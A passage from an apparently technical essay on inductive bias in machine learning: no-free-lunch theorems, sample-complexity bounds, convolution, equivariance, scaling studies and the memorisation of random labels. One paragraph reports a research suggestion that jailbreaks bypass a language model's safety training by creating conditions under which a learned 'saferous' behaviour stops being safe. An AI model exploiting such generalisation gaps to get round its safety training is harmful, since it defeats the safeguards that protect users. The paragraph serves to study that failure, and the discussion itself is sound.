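The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the function fits all three examples, but it sends 0 to 9. Multiplying the product by each number from 0 to 18 gives 19 functions that fit, each sending 0 to a different value, and no other cubics fit. A learner that considers only cubics therefore cuts the candidates from 288 quintillion to 19, but every answer is still equally common among them.

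### A learner without preferences stays at chance

Suppose a learner tries to avoid bias by giving all 19^19 functions the same prior probability. Bayes's rule eliminates the functions that do not fit the three examples and leaves the rest equally probable. The probability that 0 maps to 0 is then 19^15/19^16, or 1 in 19, the same as before the learner saw any examples. It stays at 1 in 19 until the learner sees the answer for 0.

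Guessing functions and testing them does no better. Suppose the learner randomly picks a function that fits the training data and checks it on five more inputs. The function has a 1 in 19^5 chance of passing, or about 1 in 2.5 million. The learner can keep picking until a function passes, but that function's outputs on the other 11 inputs are still random, each with a 1 in 19 chance of being right. The learner therefore needs a way to find good functions as well as a held-out test to reject bad ones.

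Philosophers knew the problem long before computers existed. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that logic cannot show that the future will resemble the past, and that citing past success assumes what it is meant to prove. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman pointed out that past observations always fit several patterns, which continue in different ways. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learning program needs some bias to generalize beyond its training examples. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that if all possible tasks count equally, every learning algorithm has the same average error on unseen inputs. Researchers call such results no-free-lunch theorems.

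Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous days. Three mornings have eight possible histories. A prediction method specifies one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each way the first could turn out) and four for the third. That makes seven guesses with two options each, so there are 2^7, or 128, methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories and three mistakes in one history. Counted over all eight histories, a method that expects more of the same therefore does no better than one that expects a change.

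Ebtekar and colleagues apply Goodman's point to AI safety. They call a response "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition held throughout training, every example of a safe response was also saferous, so the same training could have taught either. They suggest that most jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a language model's safety training) work by creating a situation where such a condition no longer holds.

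### Past tasks do not remove the problem

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies when a learner tries to pick up a preference, such as one for simple functions, from earlier tasks and bring it to the next one. They number the tasks and treat each one as a single example, whose input is the task's number and whose output is its whole table. In the 19-value case, a learner might have seen the complete table for each of the first thousand tasks. Whatever those tables were, even if every task was to return the input, the sequences of tasks that fit this history divide equally among all 19^19 possible tables for the next task.

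The same argument applies to evolution. Imagine an unlimited population of creatures, each born with one fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs. Each day they all receive one input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 of the survivors will get through a fourth day with a new input. Unless the original population contained a disproportionate number of creatures that generalize, selection won't produce them.

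Neither real populations nor real learners start out uniform. Priors learned from earlier data are very useful in practice, but learning them requires an earlier bias, and the first bias cannot come from experience alone.

### What a restriction buys

A learner that can rule out most functions in advance is in a very different situation. Suppose the true function belongs to a known class *H* with |*H*| members, and both the training examples and the later inputs come independently from the same source. The learner picks any function in *H* that fits all *m* training examples. A standard argument from the theory that grew out of Valiant's work shows how many examples are enough.

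Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad function gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all *m* examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*|*e*^(−ε*m*). To keep this below some small number δ, it is enough to have

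*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of choosing a function that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions in the class. If ε is 0.1, doubling the number of functions adds about seven examples.

Consider a task with 30 yes-or-no features as input and one yes-or-no answer. It has 2^30 possible inputs, or about 1.07 billion. Suppose the learner should be wrong at most 10% of the time, with 95% confidence, so that ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. If every function is allowed, |*H*| is 2 to the power of 1.07 billion, and its natural logarithm is about 744 million. By the formula, about 7.4 billion examples are enough, which is several times the number of distinct inputs. This is more than the task requires, because the formula is conservative. If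 all inputs are equally likely, about 2.5 billion random examples would cover 90% of them, but a learner that succeeds this way has memorised the answers to nearly all the inputs.

Now suppose the learner knows that the true function can be described in 1,000 bits in some fixed code. There are at most 2^1000 such functions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 693. The formula then gives (693 + 3)/0.1, or about 7,000 examples. If inputs are equally likely, the learner will have seen fewer than 1 in 150,000 of them, so almost all the inputs it gets right will be ones it has not seen.

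### Choosing the small class

The bound depends on the number of functions in the class but not on which functions they are. Ebtekar and colleagues show why this matters by comparing the class of straight lines *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ with the class of cubics *x*³ − 4*x*² + *a*₁*x* + *a*₀ in the 19-value example. Each class has two adjustable numbers, so it has 19², or 361, members, compared with 130,321 for all cubics.

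In both classes, the first two examples determine a single function, so the third can serve as a check. The line through the first two examples returns its input, and it correctly predicts the third example, in which 11 goes to 11. The cubic through them, which sends 0 to 9, also predicts the third example correctly. The formula gives the same guarantee for either class, as long as that class contains the true function.

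The second class is rigged, because its first two terms come from a cubic that Ebtekar and colleagues had built to fit these examples, and the bound holds only for a class chosen before seeing the examples. But somebody who happened to choose that class beforehand would have the same guarantee as somebody who chose straight lines. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't always safe either. The function that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but low-degree polynomials fit it very badly.

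More refined bounds have the same limitation. For infinite classes of yes-or-no functions, theorists replace ln |*H*| with the VC dimension, which measures how flexibly a class can fit arbitrary labels. Suppose we choose any function *g* and reverse the answer of every function in a class wherever *g* outputs yes. If *g* is very complicated, the new functions may be too, but the VC dimension of the class stays the same.

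These bounds protect against overfitting, where a function does well on the training data and badly on new data, but not against underfitting, where no function in the class does well even on the training data. Engineers can see underfitting and try another class. But the functions in every class they are prepared to try count towards |*H*|, so if they set no limit on the search, *H* again includes all possible functions.

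### Real tasks are not random tables

Wolpert's average gives equal weight to every possible table, and nearly all tables are noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) that the tasks people care about differ so much from noise that one general learner can handle many kinds of them. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that outputs the data. Random data almost never have a short program. The probability that a random string can be shortened by *k* bits is at most 2^(1−*k*), which for 100 bits is less than 1 in 10^29.

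Their first experiments show that trained networks can compress real labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability *p*, a suitable code can store that label in about −log₂ *p* bits. For someone who already has the inputs, storing all the labels takes the sum of these bits plus the bits needed to describe the network.

CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training photographs in ten equally common categories, so random labels would take 3.32 bits each, or about 166,000 bits in total. A network with an average loss of 0.49 could encode the real labels in about 35,000 bits, but this would save space only if the network itself fit in the remaining 131,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. Ordinary networks are far larger, so Goldblum and colleagues used a method that also compresses the network. Even counting the network and the decompression code, they greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10,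 the similar CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried. This would almost never be possible with random labels. People mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so the result is weak evidence about all possible tasks, but tasks with an expected pattern are also the ones people want learners for.

In another experiment, they gave image networks data that were not images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a picture in which every pixel held one feature. These networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, and here the neighbours had nothing to do with each other. The networks still predicted well. To explain why, Goldblum and colleagues used a more flexible version of the finite-class bound, in which each function *h* has its own prior probability P(*h*). With a probability of at least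 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error on training data + √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

This bound covers every function, but its guarantee is weaker for functions with a low prior probability. Suppose each bit in a function's description halves its prior probability. With 7,000 examples and δ at 0.05, a 100-bit function can do at most 7 percentage points worse on new data than in training, and a 1,000-bit function at most 22 points worse. The trained image networks could be compressed so far that the bound accounted for most of their performance on the tables. This is good evidence that a bias built for one domain can help in another, though it doesn't show that an image network is the best choice for predicting airline delays.

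Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether language models favour simple sequences. They generated number sequences from short formulas that combined 2 and the position *i* using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did.

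GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human writing, so a simpler version of the test used GPT-2 networks with random weights, which had seen no text. They also produced repetitive sequences such as 0, 1, 0, 1 far more often than a uniform choice would. Repetition is only the most basic kind of regularity, but the result shows that a network can have a bias before it receives any data.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested the common belief that small training sets need small models. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image network, does well on the two CIFAR datasets but poorly on the much larger ImageNet, while a large vision transformer does the reverse. The researchers combined the two networks' scores, giving the transformer a share *c*, and added a penalty proportional to *c*² to the loss. The combination therefore relied on the transformer only as far as the data justified it, and worked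 well on both the small and the large datasets.

They also argue that choosing among models by their results on held-out data is safer than it seems. They calculate that when 20,000 held-out examples are used to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's true error will almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. The formula as they print it gives a smaller gap of 2.4 percentage points.

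They conclude that no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in decisions about how to build models. This is right about Wolpert's average, which does not describe the real world. After a million 1s in a row, a learner with his uniform weights would still consider 0 and 1 equally likely to come next. But the original count does not depend on that average. The line and the cubic in the 19-value example are both highly compressible, yet they give different answers for 0, so compressibility rules out some candidates but does not determine which remaining one is correct.

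Ebtekar and colleagues accept the experimental findings but ask what "low complexity" is relative to, and why we should expect it to continue. Success on past datasets cannot justify that expectation, because their counting argument for past tasks already covers inferring the next task from earlier ones. Whether a preference for simplicity can be justified in some other way is a separate dispute.

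### Justification relative to a class

Wolpert replied to critics of his uniform average that anyone who claims an algorithm beats chance must first show that the real distribution of tasks favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden of proof is on him, because assuming that all tasks are equally likely amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They keep a weaker theorem that doesn't need this assumption. Every method that takes only data as input does badly on some task on which another method does well.

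Sterkenburg and Grünwald then point out that many standard methods take both data and a class of functions chosen by the user. One such method picks the function that makes the fewest errors on the training data. On average, its error on new data exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most √(ln |*H*| / 2*m*), whatever the task, where |*H*| is the number of functions in the class and *m* is the number of training examples. For the class of 1,000-bit functions and 35,000 examples, this is 10 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the function with the most training errors, ends up equally close to the worst function in the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it absurd to call the two methods equally justified, as Wolpert's equivalence claim would imply. The first method is justified relative to the class, because nobody who uses the same class can do much better.

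This is consistent with Wolpert's theorem. For almost every way of labelling the 1.07 billion inputs in the earlier example, each of the 2^1000 functions in the class is wrong on between 49.9% and 50.1% of the inputs. The best and worst functions are then almost equally accurate, and so are the two methods. The sensible method has an advantage only on tasks where the class contains a function that does much better than chance.

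Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this does not justify the choice of class, and that defending the choice leads back to Hume's problem. They still consider the approach an improvement, because an engineer can give specific reasons for choosing a class for a particular task without having to show that the world as a whole is favourable to learning.

Deep learning fits this account less well because it is hard to separate the learning method from the class of functions. The small digit network has 78,601 adjustable values. If the computer stores each value in 32 bits, the network can represent up to 2^2,515,232 functions, and the finite-class bound requires about 17 million examples. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, but networks of this size learn it well. The number of functions therefore cannot explain why the network generalizes. The explanation has to include which functions training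 tends to find, and engineers influence that through the network's design and training without writing down a class.

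## Assumptions built into the network's architecture

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the connections between them. Engineers choose it before training, and it determines which functions the weights can express. Engineers can therefore use it to build in a general assumption about the world, for example that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. The network then learns what a cat looks like during training.

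### What a convolution assumes

The standard example is the convolutional layer, the main component of image networks in the 2010s. A network's first layer might take a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and produce 16 maps of the same size, each showing where some pattern occurs. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the photograph holds 3,072 numbers, and the maps hold 16 × 1,024, or 16,384. A fully connected layer, like those in the digit network, would have a separate weight for each pair of input and output. It would need 3,072 × 16,384 weights, or about 50 million, not counting the constant that each unit adds.

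A convolutional layer needs only 432 weights because it makes two assumptions. The first, called locality, is that nearby pixels matter together, so each output depends only on the 3-by-3 square of pixels around its position. Each square holds 27 numbers, so the 16,384 outputs need 27 × 16,384 = 442,368 weights, about 114 times fewer than without locality. The second assumption is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, so all positions in a map use the same 27 weights. This weight sharing divides the number of weights by another 1,024, leaving 16 × 27 = 432 for the layer's 16 maps.

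On a grey image, one set of nine weights might be −1, 0 and 1 in each of its three rows. It gives 0 over blank paper or solid ink and 3 where paper on the left meets ink on the right, so it marks the left edges of strokes. Training finds such weights without an engineer choosing them. The gradient for a shared weight adds up contributions from all 1,024 positions, so an edge in one corner of one photograph improves edge detection everywhere. A fully connected layer would have to learn about edges separately at each position.

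A fully connected layer can compute everything a convolution can if most of its weights are zero and the rest repeat. Using a convolution only rules out functions, which helps if those functions are wrong for the task. A deep network of local convolutions can still recognise large objects because stacking layers widens the area they cover. Two 3-by-3 layers together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and sixteen cover 33 by 33.

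Either assumption can be false. In passport photographs, for example, position matters because an eye-like shape near the chin is not an eye. For such tasks, the survey *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes locally connected layers, which keep locality but give each position its own weights, like the version with 442,368 weights above. It warns that these layers can perform much worse than convolutions when the task doesn't need separate weights for each position.

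### Equivariance

If an object in the photograph moves five pixels to the right, its marks on the 16 maps also move five pixels to the right, except near the edges. This property is called equivariance. A function *f* is equivariant to a transformation *g* if

*f*(*g* · *x*) = ρ(*g*) *f*(*x*)

where ρ(*g*) is the matching transformation of the output. If the output should not change at all, so that *f*(*g* · *x*) = *f*(*x*), the function is invariant. The label "cat" should be invariant to shifts. As *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains, a network can get there from equivariant maps by adding up each map over all positions, which records that a pattern occurred but not where.

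A network that simulates molecules takes the positions of the atoms and predicts the molecule's energy and the force on each atom. Rotating the molecule 90 degrees about the z-axis leaves its energy unchanged but rotates every force with it, so a force of (1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0). Designers can build this symmetry into the network's arithmetic, but the network still has to learn from data how strongly atoms attract each other.

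The finite-class bound gives a rough estimate of how much data a symmetry saves. A task with *N* possible inputs and yes-or-no answers has 2^*N* possible functions. If a symmetry groups the inputs into sets of *k* that must share an answer, only 2^(*N*/*k*) functions remain. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, so the number of examples required falls by a factor of roughly *k*.

In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, independent researcher Adly (2026) tested this kind of prediction on an artificial task. The inputs were points in a ring, and the labels alternated around it so that turning the ring by 1/*n* of a circle left them unchanged, with *n* between 1 and 12. The symmetric network scored all *n* rotated copies of a point and averaged the scores. It saved about as much data as predicted, compared with an ordinary network of the same size, but the more cautious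 of two error ranges included no saving, and a repeat with finer steps was inconclusive. More clearly, a network that averaged over the same number of copies but rotated them by the wrong angles did worse than a network with no built-in symmetry.

### Hard and soft biases

Whatever its weights, a convolution cannot detect one pattern at the top of an image and a different one at the bottom within the same feature map. Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, calls such a restriction a hard bias. A soft bias leaves every function available but steers training towards some of them. As a prior, a hard bias gives the excluded functions a probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise under Bayes's rule. A soft bias gives the functions it disfavours a small probability, which data can overcome. For example, a function that starts out 10,000 times less probable than its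 rival overtakes it after 14 examples if each example is twice as probable under that function as under the rival.

Data augmentation is a common way to teach a network a symmetry without strictly enforcing it. Engineers add altered copies of the training examples and keep the labels. Shifting an image of a 9 by up to two pixels in each direction, for example, turns one labelled example into 25. The shifted copies express the same assumption as weight sharing, that position doesn't matter, but a fully connected network can learn it only approximately. Engineers still need to know which changes preserve the label. A 9 rotated half a turn looks like a 6, so adding copies rotated that far would train the network to label 6s as 9s.

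Another soft method adds a penalty to the loss. Glowacki trained networks to tell apart two kinds of jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. The underlying physics has Lorentz symmetry, meaning it is the same for observers who face in different directions or move at different speeds. But detectors distort what they record, so the symmetry holds only roughly in the data, and a hard constraint could be too strict. Glowacki applied a random Lorentz transformation to each jet and penalised the squared difference between the network's outputs for the original and transformed jets.

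On the two particles used in training, accuracy was 94.0% with the penalty and 94.2% without it. When Glowacki replaced one of them with top quarks, which were not in the training data, the penalty raised a ranking score from 0.42 to 0.53. Guessing gives 0.50, so the penalty kept the network from being systematically wrong but did not make it useful on top quarks.

Networks can learn a symmetry quite accurately from augmentation. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer without built-in rotational symmetry to predict the properties of atomic structures. They rotated the test structures and measured how far the predictions departed from what the symmetry requires. For a typical structure, this departure was 10% as large as the total error for energies and 31% as large for forces, so imperfect symmetry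 was a minor source of error for energies, though less clearly so for forces.

Augmentation teaches a network only the transformations it includes. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) points out that engineers seldom include every orientation, and that nothing in a plain network's architecture extends a symmetry to the missing ones. When the training data did include every orientation, the plain network matched the equivariant network on the task, but its symmetry never became exact.

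Adly reports that augmentation exactly matched built-in symmetry when the augmented network also averaged its scores over rotated copies of the input at test time. This result is weak evidence about augmentation in general, because the network already averaged those scores during training, and averaging them at test time too made its computation the same as the symmetric network's.

Some researchers combine the hard and soft approaches. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) describes earlier work that loosened a symmetry constraint during training and restored it for testing. This can improve results even when the symmetry is exact, probably because a constraint limits the path gradient descent can take through the weights as well as the functions it can reach. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) reports that two networks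 with loosened constraints recognised three-dimensional shapes better than a strictly equivariant one, whether they trained on all of the dataset or part of it. With a quarter of the data, they scored 55% and 53%, while the strictly equivariant network scored 49%, although repeated runs varied by two to four points.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tested whether computer vision needs convolution's assumptions, which had seemed essential for years, by removing most of them. They used a transformer, an architecture other researchers had designed for translating text. They cut each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, converted each patch into a list of numbers, added a learned list that identified the patch's position, and treated the patches like words in a sentence.

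A transformer combines information through attention. For every patch, the network computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies each patch's query with the keys of all patches, uses the softmax formula to convert the results into shares that add up to 1, and averages the values, weighted by those shares. Any patch can therefore draw on any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn during training which patches are neighbours. The architecture still assumes, in weaker form, that the pixels within a patch belong together and that the same weights can process every patch.

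Which architecture did better depended on the amount of training data. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the vision transformers scored a few percentage points below comparably sized ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. After training on Google's private collection of 303 million labelled images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same collection, and used about a quarter of the computation. On random subsets of that collection, a small transformer did much worse than a ResNet requiring similar computation with 9 million images, but better with 90 million.

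Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their transformer had learned some of what a convolution assumes. The lists of numbers it used to represent position were similar for patches that were close together, and parts of its early layers attended mainly to nearby patches.

Later tests of both vision transformers and convolutional networks weakened this conclusion. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), another group soon set out to show that vision transformers don't need such huge datasets, and ResNets reached similar accuracy once researchers trained them with modern methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced a purely convolutional network that could compete with the leading vision transformers of the time.

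Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, then trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images. Their best one reached 90.4% on ImageNet after roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's chips. They estimated that two published transformers, which scored 90.2% and 90.3%, would have needed 120,000 and 130,000 core-hours on the same chips. They had not trained the transformers themselves, and their own networks were optimised for those chips, so the small differences mean little. Still, the comparison gives no sign that convolution holds a network back, even with billions of images. Convolution's advantage with small datasets has held up better, though good training methods reduce it.

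Locality seems easier to give up than convolution's other assumption, weight sharing. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes transformers that treat every pixel as a separate word and have no built-in information about which pixels are close together. In all three kinds of task tested, they outperformed comparable networks with locality built in. They still used the same weights for every pixel. In the count above, this sharing cut the number of weights by a factor of 1,024, compared with 114 for locality.

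### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

The best-known case of engineers dropping a built-in symmetry is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The architecture of AlphaFold 2 was built around the fact that a protein keeps its shape when it turns or moves. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, has no such constraint and learns the symmetry from randomly rotated and shifted training examples. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several systems for generating molecules or predicting their properties that have followed AlphaFold 3's approach. Their designers found that this training method gave similar results to a built-in symmetry, with simpler code and less computation.

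AlphaFold 3 changed much else and also predicts structures that include DNA and small molecules, so this was not a controlled test of symmetry. Rotation is also well suited to augmentation, because the symmetry is exact and known in advance, and a program can rotate a training structure any number of times with very little computation each time. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* adds that the systems on its list need only a limited set of symmetries, including the angle-preserving ones that transformers learned efficiently in its experiments.

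### Symmetry at larger scales

If networks can learn symmetries from data, the advantage of building them in might disappear as data and computation grow. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, using simulated scenes where three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They trained a standard transformer and a similar one with built-in symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts to predict how the objects would move next. Training runs for both used between 10^16 and 10^19 arithmetic operations.

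The symmetric network's loss was about half the standard one's at every budget. For a budget of *C* operations, they fitted these curves to the lowest achievable loss:

standard: *L* = 1.03 / *C*^0.268

symmetric: *L* = 0.14 / *C*^0.236

On the first curve, halving the loss takes about 13 times as much computation, so the built-in symmetry was worth roughly a 13-fold increase in computation. The experiment gives no good reason to expect the curves to cross. Extrapolated, they meet near 10^27 operations, but the error ranges of their exponents overlap. A more practical problem is that two networks with the same operation count could differ tenfold in actual training time in these experiments, because the software and chips handle symmetric layers less efficiently, which could cancel most of the advantage.

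Brehmer and colleagues also varied the amount of data at a fixed budget. The symmetric network's lead was much larger on small datasets, but augmentation removed it when the networks trained on the same data thousands of times. When they trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the symmetric network kept its lead.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Each network's error fell as a power of the computation, *C*^(−γ), but the exponent γ differed between networks. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

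| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | Exponent γ | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message-passing network | None | 0.142 | 132 times |
| EGNN | Works with vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Uses only distances and angles | 0.255 | 15 times |
| eSEN | Works with more detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 6 times |

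The order was the same when measured by training time on identical chips, so slower software does not explain it. Encouraging symmetry during training, without building it into the network, did not close the gap. Adding a symmetry penalty left the plain network's exponent unchanged and required six times as much computation per training example. In a test with 1% of the data and 100 passes over it, data augmentation kept the plain network from overfitting, but its exponent stayed at about 0.14 and it fell further behind eSEN as computation grew.

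The four networks also differ in ways other than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for instance, considers four atoms at a time. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh made a cleaner comparison between versions of eSEN, and its exponent rose when they let it use more detailed geometric quantities. But every version of eSEN respects rotation, so this comparison shows the value of geometric detail, not of symmetry. They also could not get standard transformers to train stably on this task, so their results don't cover the kind of network that AlphaFold 3 and Domina and colleagues used. Domina and colleagues cite several recent studies in which unconstrained networks matched or beat symmetric ones on atomic benchmarks.

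Both scaling studies found that symmetry still helps with plenty of data, at least at budgets far below those of the largest commercial models, but they differ on whether its advantage grows. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, treats that question as open. It mentions work suggesting that exact symmetry can even slow improvement as data grow, and calls for more systematic comparisons of built-in symmetry and augmentation.

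Networks with built-in symmetry have sometimes done well with very little data. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, discusses NequIP, an equivariant network that predicts forces between atoms. Trained on 133 configurations of water and ice, NequIP was at least as accurate as an earlier model trained on 133,500. *Position* warns that this is the best case, from a single system, and that the two models differed in more than symmetry. It gives more weight to a comparison between versions of NequIP, in which letting the network use directions as well as distances made its error fall faster as the training data increased.

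*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) cites a similar example from image recognition. In experiments on classifying textures with limited training data, a rotation-invariant network beat convolutional networks trained on rotated copies, a form of data augmentation. The tutorial reports, however, that augmentation was sometimes more accurate on small datasets than building in symmetry by first turning each part of the input to a standard orientation, though the built-in method improved faster as data grew.

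### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton. He claims that 70 years of AI research show that general methods that exploit computation win by a large margin. Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but a program using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

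Sutton thinks this keeps happening because researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, while its cost keeps falling. Built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but it takes researchers' time and complicates their methods in ways that make it harder to use more computation. Progress then levels off until a simpler method overtakes theirs. He wants researchers to build in only methods for discovering structure and leave out their own ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries".

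Sutton's example from vision does not fit this advice well. He praises modern networks for dropping hand-made features and using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", which are ideas about space and symmetry. Ebtekar and colleagues note that convolutional networks have largely given way to methods with weaker built-in structure, which partly supports him. But their counting argument means that some structure must remain. Smith and colleagues say their result reinforces the bitter lesson, because data and computation mattered most for any sensibly designed network. Their claim is milder than Sutton's, since the built-in assumption made little difference either way in their comparison, whereas he predicts that it eventually does harm.

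Most of the failures on Sutton's list were guesses about how people exercise tacit skills, such as playing chess, hearing words or seeing objects. Sutton himself warns against "building in how we think we think". The rotational symmetry of a molecule, by contrast, is a fact about molecules that doesn't depend on how anyone thinks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh argue from their results that networks should not be left to discover such basic symmetries, especially at large scale.

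Engineers still build in some symmetries even where they have otherwise followed Sutton's advice. *Position* reports that chemistry models fail entirely if their predictions depend on the order in which identical atoms are listed. The output of the standard transformer in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment also did not depend on the order of its inputs. Augmentation is a poor substitute for building in this symmetry. Three angles can describe any rotation, but ten identical atoms can be listed in 3,628,800 orders and twenty in more than 10^18, so a network could be trained on only a tiny share of them.

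Sutton's argument also concerns the falling cost of computation, but more computation does not always produce more data. A chess program can generate millions of games by playing itself, while finding a new protein structure usually requires laboratory work. When data is scarce, a true assumption can replace the missing observations. Data augmentation does this too, by using computation and known symmetries to generate extra examples. AlphaFold 3 therefore supports the bitter lesson less than it first appears to. Its engineers kept the knowledge that rotation does not change a protein's shape, but moved it from the architecture into the training data.

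## Why trained networks tend toward simple functions

Architecture rules out some functions but leaves far too many to explain why training tends to find ones that work on new images. A common explanation is that training tends to find simple functions among those that fit the data. Good evidence supports this tendency, but researchers disagree about whether it explains why networks succeed.

### Networks can memorise random labels

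Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) presented the best-known version of the puzzle in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the label of every training photograph in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten categories chosen at random, so the labels no longer had any relation to the photographs. They then trained several standard networks on the random labels, using the same settings as for the real labels. The results below are for networks trained without data augmentation or any penalty on complicated functions.

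| Network | Weights | New photographs, after real labels | Training photographs, after random labels | New photographs, after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Fully connected, one layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

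All four networks fitted the real training labels perfectly, and they fitted the random labels almost as well. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network memorised 95% of the random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks even fitted labels attached to pure noise.

A proof by Zhang and colleagues makes this less surprising. They showed that a network with one intermediate layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any chosen outputs for *n* different inputs of *d* numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which they cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception had. The small Inception could have memorised the real labels too and scored about 10% on new photographs, but it scored 86%.

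No bound based only on the size of the class or its VC dimension can account for this. When trained on random labels, the small Inception was right on all the training photographs and wrong on 90% of new ones, a gap of 90 percentage points. Training on the real labels uses the same class of functions and the same number of examples, so a bound that depends only on these must allow a 90-point gap there too. Such a bound guarantees no better accuracy than random guessing.

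Considering only the functions that gradient descent can reach does not give a useful bound. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that this set is still far too large, because the same procedure also reached functions that memorise random labels in the experiment.

Penalties and data augmentation help, but they are not the explanation either. With augmentation and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the small Inception's score rose from 85.8% to 89.1%. The difference was larger on ImageNet, where accuracy on new photographs was 59.8% without any of these aids, 73.0% with augmentation alone and 77.8% with all of them. But even 59.8% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, so something else must be leading the network towards good functions.

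### How gradient descent breaks ties

A model with only two weights shows how a training procedure can choose between functions that fit equally well. The model multiplies two input numbers by *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adds the products. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with a target of 5, so the model fits perfectly whenever

*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5

The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy this, and so do infinitely many others.

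If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, or (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5) × (1, 2), so every step is a multiple of (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights move to (0.5, 1), then to (0.75, 1.5), halving the error each time. They converge to (1, 2), the solution closest to the starting point. Because the starting point was zero, this is also the solution with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

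Starting from (2, −1), the model also outputs 0 for the training example, so it takes the same steps and ends at (3, 1).

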